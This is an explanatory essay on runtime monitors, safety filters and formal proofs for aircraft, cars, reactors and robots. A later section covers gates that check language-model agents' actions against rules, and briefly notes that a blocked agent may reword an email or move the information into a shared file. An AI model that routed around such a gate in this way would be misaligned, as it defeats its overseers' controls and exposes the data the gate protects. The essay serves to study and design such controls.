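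The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets people control its small robots over the internet. Its staff can't check every program that users submit, so they treat the programs as black boxes and use a filter based on barrier functions to stop the robots from colliding. This is good evidence that the method can handle unknown controllers. Unlike cars on a road, though, the robots work in a 12-by-14-foot arena where motion-capture cameras track their positions.

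### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the aircraft rolled its wings level and pulled up by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

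The US Air Force had started fitting the system responsible, Auto GCAS, in the autumn of 2014. It is a Simplex design with a human pilot as the complex controller. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system carries out the recovery. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to level followed by a 5g pull-up. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trusted it partly because they already trained to fly it themselves.

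The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery counts as free of nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

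The system also doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Nor does it act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave deliberate gaps in the protection.

We can tell little from one rescue about how often the system succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. The rescue is convincing evidence that the method works in real flight, because the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving towards the ground. It is weaker evidence that the method would work with learned controllers, which might put an aircraft into situations that human pilots rarely create.

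### A standard, and several backups at once

ASTM, an international standards organisation, has published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. Its first edition, F3269-17, used the Simplex architecture. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition allows other kinds of safety filter. They see the standard as a near-term route to certifying controllers that engineers can't verify by conventional methods.

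The standard also describes aircraft with several backup controllers, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict, like the obstacle detector and rear guard in the earlier example of a car with a lorry close behind. For example, a climb to avoid the ground might take the aircraft into another aircraft's path.

One research system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. This keeps the backups separate and easy to verify, but the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. An integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids every danger, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop. Either way, engineers still have to connect the proofs about the separate backups, for example by assume-guarantee reasoning.

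### When the braking assumption fails

The proof of the 50-metre rule assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. If ice cuts this to 3, the car covers 10 metres during the delay and about 67 while braking, so it needs about 77 metres to stop. Even if the monitor, switch and backup all work as designed, the backup takes over at 50 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second.

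Engineers could make the rule safe by always assuming icy roads and having the backup take over at 77 metres. But if the complex controller normally starts to brake gently 65 metres from a red light, the backup would override it at every red light, even in summer.

They could instead monitor the assumption and change the rule when it fails. The car needs to detect ice before the backup brakes, because by then it has less than 40 metres left and needs 67 to stop. Gentle braking earlier in the journey doesn't show whether the road has enough grip for hard braking, since a road that allows braking at 1 metre per second squared may not allow 5. The car needs other early evidence, such as the temperature, slipping wheels or warnings from other vehicles.

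Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposes writing the assumptions into the proof itself:

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*,

where *S* is the design, *R* is the requirement and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the assumptions. Engineers can then ask what would make each assumption false, and often generate a monitor for it automatically. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, similarly recommend that engineers treat verification as provisional and keep rechecking its assumptions after deployment.

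Some assumptions are impossible to monitor directly. On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly after one of its sensor units restarted. The restart procedure relied on the assumption that at most one of the unit's accelerometers was faulty, but two were. Rushby notes that a monitor could not simply have checked this, because systems can't always identify their faulty components. He suggests also watching for behaviour that never occurred in testing. Such behaviour might indicate a violated assumption or just a harmless situation that nobody tested, so the best response is sometimes only to record it.

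Many learned systems have a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs by comparing new data with the training data. Leahy and colleagues warn against relying on these detectors or ordinary runtime monitors to show that a model no longer matches the world, because neither is designed to do that. A road covered in thin, clear ice may look just like thousands of wet roads in the training data, so the detector doesn't flag it even though the braking model is wrong. A lorry with strange paintwork may set the detector off even though the car can brake for it perfectly well.

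### What to monitor

Rushby expects little benefit from monitoring critical software against each component's own requirements. Developers have already tested such software thoroughly against those requirements, and many serious problems arise at the level of the whole system.

In February 2005, for example, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed fuel transfer, and the healthier one was in charge. It generated the right commands, but one of its faults prevented it from sending them to the pumps. The backup systems did nothing because the two computers had not both reported failure. The requirements were faulty, so checking the computers against them would not have revealed the problem.

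A monitor that measured the fuel in each tank could have raised the alarm. However, it would need a requirement whose violation it could detect. "The pumps eventually move fuel" doesn't work, because at any moment they might still do so later. Rushby suggests adding a deadline, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour". In general, monitoring can guarantee only that something bad never happens, not that something good eventually does.

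### Choosing the response

After a monitor detects a problem, the system still needs a safe way to respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that finds a car's brakes weaker than required. The car could brake earlier from then on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. On ice, the car in the braking example could slow to 15 metres per second. At that speed it needs only 45 metres to stop, so the 50-metre rule is safe again. Someone has to work out and verify such a response beforehand, and different faults would need different responses.

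Sometimes a backup controller has no safe response. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. Waymo's taxis waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco, which was reasonable for each car but bad for the city. An aircraft can't stop in flight. If a system has already left the safe set, no proof covers its later behaviour, and the backup may only be able to reduce the damage.

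An unnecessary intervention can also be dangerous. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to regain control of an Airbus A300 that was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A built-in check in the display system treated the correct reading as a sensor fault because the rate was so high. The system reset itself, and the pilots' displays went blank during the recovery.

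Rushby thinks engineers should choose responses at the level of the whole aircraft, where they can see when a reset that is reasonable for one unit would leave the pilots without instruments. He also notes that a precise diagnosis is often unnecessary. A jet engine can fail in many ways, but the crew can only leave it alone, reduce power, shut it down or use its fire extinguisher, so a monitor needs only enough information to choose among those four responses.

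A monitor also adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller could do the whole job, or if engineers can exhaustively verify the existing controller.

### Limits on the actions of software agents

Developers now use similar monitors for language-model agents. An agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking, and a program called a gate checks the action against written rules before it takes effect.

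*Soteria* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a contract, which states what must be true of the tool's inputs before a call and of its results afterwards. It also uses rules about the whole sequence of calls. One example, slightly simplified, is

∀*c*₁: Cancel(*x*). ∃*c*₂: Look-up(*x*′). *c*₂ ≺ *c*₁ ∧ *x* = *x*′.

The agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it. A gate can check this rule exactly by keeping a list of earlier calls. The rule doesn't require the customer to have asked for the cancellation, so an agent could look up the wrong reservation, cancel it and still comply.

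*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into logic and restricts what the model can generate so that it follows them. The paper reports 100% compliance and no harm on several benchmarks. One would hope for full compliance from a system that enforces the rules directly. The absence of harm is a weaker result, because it depends on the rules covering every kind of harm the benchmarks measured, and real users may run into others.

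Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies which rules a gate can enforce at all. His example is an assistant with three rules:

- It never emails personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day.
- It sends nothing after the user withdraws permission.

A gate can enforce the second and third rules exactly, by keeping a running total for each recipient and recording whether the user has withdrawn permission. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Adding a deadline would let a monitor detect a missing confirmation, but a gate that can only block actions still couldn't make the agent send one.

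The first rule is harder because a program has to decide whether an email contains personal information, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 10 emails in 10,000 break the rule, and the program misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The gate then stops nine of the ten bad emails and about 200 harmless ones. A stricter setting would catch more bad emails but block more harmless ones. Ray shows that, for a given amount of information, there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors. A gate can always meet a limit on missed violations by blocking everything, so a guarantee about misses means little unless the false alarm rate is also given.

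Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. If the gate blocks an email, the agent may reword it or put the same information in a shared file. Ray therefore warns that recordings of agents working without a gate may not show how well the gate will perform. Developers need to test the agent and the gate together.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds that runtime monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvement. But their guarantees cover only one or a few steps, and stopping unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a later flight. It first cancels the old booking, which the rules allow. If the new ticket exceeds the spending limit, the monitor blocks the purchase and the customer is left without a flight.

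The car's monitor avoids this trap because it allows an action only if the backup can still keep the car safe afterwards. To do the same for the travel agent, the gate would have to check that an affordable seat was available, and ideally reserve it, before allowing the cancellation. Developers can write that rule for flights once they have thought of the problem. But for an agent that can use hundreds of tools, nobody has a measure like stopping distance that shows which actions still leave a safe option.

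## What a proof adds to the case for safety

A proof of the 3-metre braking rule shows only that a model of the warehouse robot obeys the rule. To conclude that the robot itself won't hit anyone, engineers also have to argue that they chose the right requirement, that the model matches the robot and the warehouse floor, and that the tool that checked the proof works.

### What can still go wrong

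In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) attributes most failures in safety-critical systems to wrong requirements. He doesn't count these failures against formal verification because he is considering small monitors and backup programs, whose requirements come directly from the safety analysis of the whole system. An error in that analysis would undermine much more than one program.

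Engineers can also have the right requirement in mind but write it down wrongly, for example by contradicting themselves. Suppose they give a theorem prover the assumptions that the robot always brakes at exactly 1 metre per second squared, that it brakes at 0.8 on a damp floor, and that the floor is sometimes damp. Because these assumptions contradict each other, the prover can derive anything from them, including that the robot never needs to brake. Engineers can rule out a contradiction by describing one possible situation in which every assumption holds.

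A consistent specification that doesn't mean what its writers intended is harder to detect, and this is Rushby's main worry. Researchers who ran automated analysis on a number of specifications in the Z notation, some of them from industry, found flaws in most. The best defence is to try to prove properties that should follow from the specification. An engineer who had specified only G(*d* > 0) might try to prove that the robot reaches its destination, and would get a counterexample in which it stays in its dock.

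Rushby also worries about what the analysis leaves out. The model may omit part of the environment, such as the damp floor. A programmer may make a mistake when turning the verified design into code, or the code may round a square root that the proof treated as exact. Rushby recommends generating tests from the most detailed specification and running them on the real computer. A failure in one of these final tests calls the whole argument into question, so fixing the bug isn't enough.

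Rushby worries least about errors in the proof tool, although non-specialists often worry about them most. Some theorem provers pass every step through a small core program, so only the core has to be right. HOL Light's core is about 400 lines long, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved it sound. In 2009, Rushby knew of no case of anyone relying on a false theorem from a major verification system. The newer tools for neural networks deserve less trust, given how many made mistakes in the 2026 competition.

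### The assurance case

Engineers bring these doubts together in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from claims about which losses must not happen, or how often they may happen, and breaks them down until each claim has evidence behind it. For the warehouse robot, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
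|---|---|---|
| The 3-metre rule prevents collisions in the model | Machine-checked proof | A bug in the prover |
| The brakes achieve at least 1 metre per second squared | Brake tests, and a rule against running on wet floors | A spill that nobody reports |
| The sensor measures the distance every half second | Sensor tests and reserved processing time | Glass doors |
| The code follows the rule | Code review and tests generated from the specification | Rounding errors |
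| Nobody steps out less than 3 metres ahead | Barriers and staff training | A visitor |

The proof supports only the first claim, but it shows engineers which other claims they need to support, because each assumption in the proof is a claim that needs its own evidence. Without the proof, they might have tested the brakes thoroughly and never asked how often the sensor takes a reading.

Assurance cases are already common for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment. UL 4600, which *Science of Safe AI* lists among the standards for autonomous driving, is built around an assurance case. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on mine-inspection drones whose assurance case centres on a drone's ability to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. The evidence includes hazard analysis, laboratory tests and simulated mines.

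Farrell and colleagues also point out that nobody has a settled way to combine results from different techniques into one defensible argument. It can even be unclear whether two techniques have checked the same property. If the proof uses the distance from the robot's bumper to the wall, but the testers measure from a sensor 20 centimetres further back, the robot could pass every test and still touch the wall.

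### From proofs to failure rates

The top claim in an assurance case is often a number, such as the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rushby explains this limit using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic types of failure, there are 100 types in all. To keep the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's lifetime to no more than one, each type must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

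Neither a proof nor the software standards produce a number like this. DO-178B, an earlier edition of the main standard for aircraft software, set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be "catastrophic". The corresponding limits on failure are roughly one in 100,000, one in 10 million and one in a billion per hour. Rushby asks how the one objective added at the "catastrophic" level, a stricter kind of test coverage, could make software a hundred times more reliable.

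He adopts an answer from Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability. All these objectives aim at software with no faults, so assessors should estimate the probability that the software has none. Littlewood calls a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Perfection is stronger than correctness, which only means that the program meets its specification.

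The probability of perfection is the share of programs that would never fail, out of all those that equally good teams might have written for the same task using the same methods. If it is 99%, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 1%, even over a thousand years. No realistic amount of testing could establish that bound directly.

### A complex channel and a simple one

A 1% chance of imperfection is still far too high for a reactor or an airliner. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how a second system can reduce the risk. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. It was required to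 fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is much simpler and uses no software.

Call the complex system channel *A* and the simple one channel *B*. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that *A* fails on a demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that *B* is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail, and *B* can fail only if it is imperfect.
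2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect *B* fails every time *A* does. The system's probability of failure is then the probability that *A* fails and *B* is imperfect.
3. Whether *B* has a flaw makes no difference to whether the next demand is one that defeats *A*. So the two probabilities multiply, and the system fails on a demand with probability at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

If both are one in 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If one of 1,000 possible versions of *B* is imperfect, and *A* fails on one of 1,000 demands, there are a million ways to pair a version with a demand. Only one of those pairs combines an imperfect *B* with a failure of *A*.

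Engineers can't do this with two ordinary channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000, because the failures tend to overlap, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem because they already assume in step 2 that the failures overlap completely.

This is useful for autonomous systems because nobody has to prove anything about channel *A*. Channel *A* could be a neural network whose failure rate engineers have measured, and channel *B* could be a small verified program.

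### Conditions for multiplying

The formula depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe by itself. This is true of a reactor that can shut down, but not of an aircraft whose backup has no safe manoeuvre left.
- The channels share almost nothing. If both rely on the same sensor, one false reading can defeat them together.
- The tests used to estimate *p*<sub>A</sub> resemble real demands. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support estimates down to about one in 10,000.
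- Doubts about *A* and doubts about *B* are independent.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that everyone has misunderstood how the reactor behaves, in which case *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are both one in ten. Otherwise, both are practically zero. Each still averages one in 1,000, but their product averages one in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure the formula gives.

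Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for causes that could make both channels fail at once, which gives a bound of about *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, partly because guidance for British nuclear plants recommends never claiming less than that for common causes. This raises the figure in the example from one in a million to 11 in a million. Almost all of that is *C*, so improving either channel would hardly reduce it.

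Another approach, by Littlewood and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for *p*<sub>B</sub>, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The doubts need not be independent, but a 15% doubt is a lot for a nuclear plant.

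The second channel, *B*, also adds its own false alarms, because either channel can shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong.

### Where the estimates come from

The weakest part of the method is the figure for *p*<sub>B</sub>. Rushby suggests one in 10,000 for errors in the formal statements, about the same for gaps in the analysis, and one in 100,000 for bugs in the verification tool. These add up to about two in 10,000, but he bases their relative sizes on personal experience, not on a count of verified programs that later failed. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Their worked example uses a much more cautious *p*<sub>B</sub> of one in 100, which gives a total of about two in 100,000 with the same *C*.

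Testing can't easily supply the missing evidence. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report their earlier finding that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite run of successful tests need not increase confidence that a program is perfect. This is because the program might instead have an extremely small failure rate.

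They therefore propose a weaker claim, that *B* is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure rate is below some tiny number ε. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years makes 100 demands on it. If ε is one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect channel has at least a 99% chance of handling them all, so in practice it is about as good as a perfect one. The bound becomes

ε × (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>,

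where *p*<sub>B</sub> is now the probability that *B* is not quasi-perfect. With one in 1,000 for each channel, this is about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from ε. To get back to roughly one in a million, ε would have to be far smaller, and testing would again struggle to support it.

Perfection is even harder to claim in an open world. The backup controller that brakes 50 metres from an obstacle is imperfect if the car ever meets ice on which it can't stop in that distance, however good the proof. Unless the operational design domain excludes ice, a realistic estimate of *p*<sub>B</sub> is close to 1, and under the formula the second channel adds almost nothing to the case for safety. The method therefore suits a reactor, or a robot in a closed warehouse, much better than a car on public roads.

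### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have accepted proofs about conventional software for years. DO-178C, the 2011 software standard, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Manufacturers can use formal analysis instead of some of the usual reviews and tests, provided they justify that the method is sound and its assumptions hold. They still have to run tests on the target computer.

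These rules call for engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which they can't do for the weights of a neural network. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyses why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. The committee then began a new standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from the same month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026.

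In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its technical guidance that for the first time covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

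In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training. It therefore asks for evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, how robust the model is, and how they will notice if it gets worse in service. Formal proof could supply some of the evidence on robustness, but it can't show that the training data were representative.

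The paper also suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if something else fully and independently verifies its output. On that reasoning, a manufacturer could let a language model write proofs, as long as a trusted checker verified every one.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It treats systems that stop learning before they enter service separately from those that continue to learn.

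### How much engineers use these methods

Even where regulators accept proofs, engineers may not use them routinely. In the industrial survey that Luckcuck cites, the most common formal technique was writing requirements, which is useful but proves nothing about a system's behaviour. Farrell and colleagues conclude in their 2026 report, based on a June 2024 workshop of 30 specialists, that some known problems already have solutions that are familiar to academics but not in regular use.

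At least six of the report's 11 case studies used model checking, program proofs or another kind of formal verification. This is weak evidence of how widely industry uses these methods, because the workshop's organisers came from research groups that work on them and several of the systems are still prototypes. One of these, a robot that helps to assess patients in emergency departments, had not yet been evaluated with real patients.

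Farrell and colleagues find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can control the surroundings. They also suggest that it may sometimes be sensible to use AI only in parts of a system that aren't safety-critical. In one of their case studies, the proposed design for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities follows a similar principle by keeping the safety system physically separate from the controller, much like the two channels at Sizewell B.

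### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of argument to much more capable AI. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The braking proof has the same three parts on a tiny scale.

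The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model or specification for a general-purpose AI. The warehouse model omitted a damp floor, and a model of a city or an economy would omit far more. Specifications are no easier to write, because harm depends on context. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges this and gives the example of a robot that spills water, which hardly matters in a laboratory but could cause a fall in the home of someone who needs help to get around. A specification would have to distinguish these cases, and countless others, in advance. Verification tools also can't yet handle networks anywhere near the size of a chatbot's, as the National Academies found.

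Defenders reply that a world model can cover one task rather than the whole world, and can allow for uncertainty by giving ranges instead of exact values, as the braking rule can for a floor of unknown grip. AI systems could help write the models, and people could inspect them. No one has to verify the whole network, because a verifier can check each plan the AI proposes before it takes effect. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this idea, with a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems' actions against a world model.

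These replies are fairly convincing for physical tasks with known dynamics, such as keeping aircraft apart or balancing an electricity grid. Engineers already have good models of these systems and can state most of what must not happen. Having AI write the models is less reassuring. People would have more formal statements to check, and Rushby considers errors in those statements the most likely way for a proof to mislead. The replies are weakest for AI that mainly talks to people. To prove that a chatbot's medical advice does no harm, engineers would need to model what each patient does after reading it.
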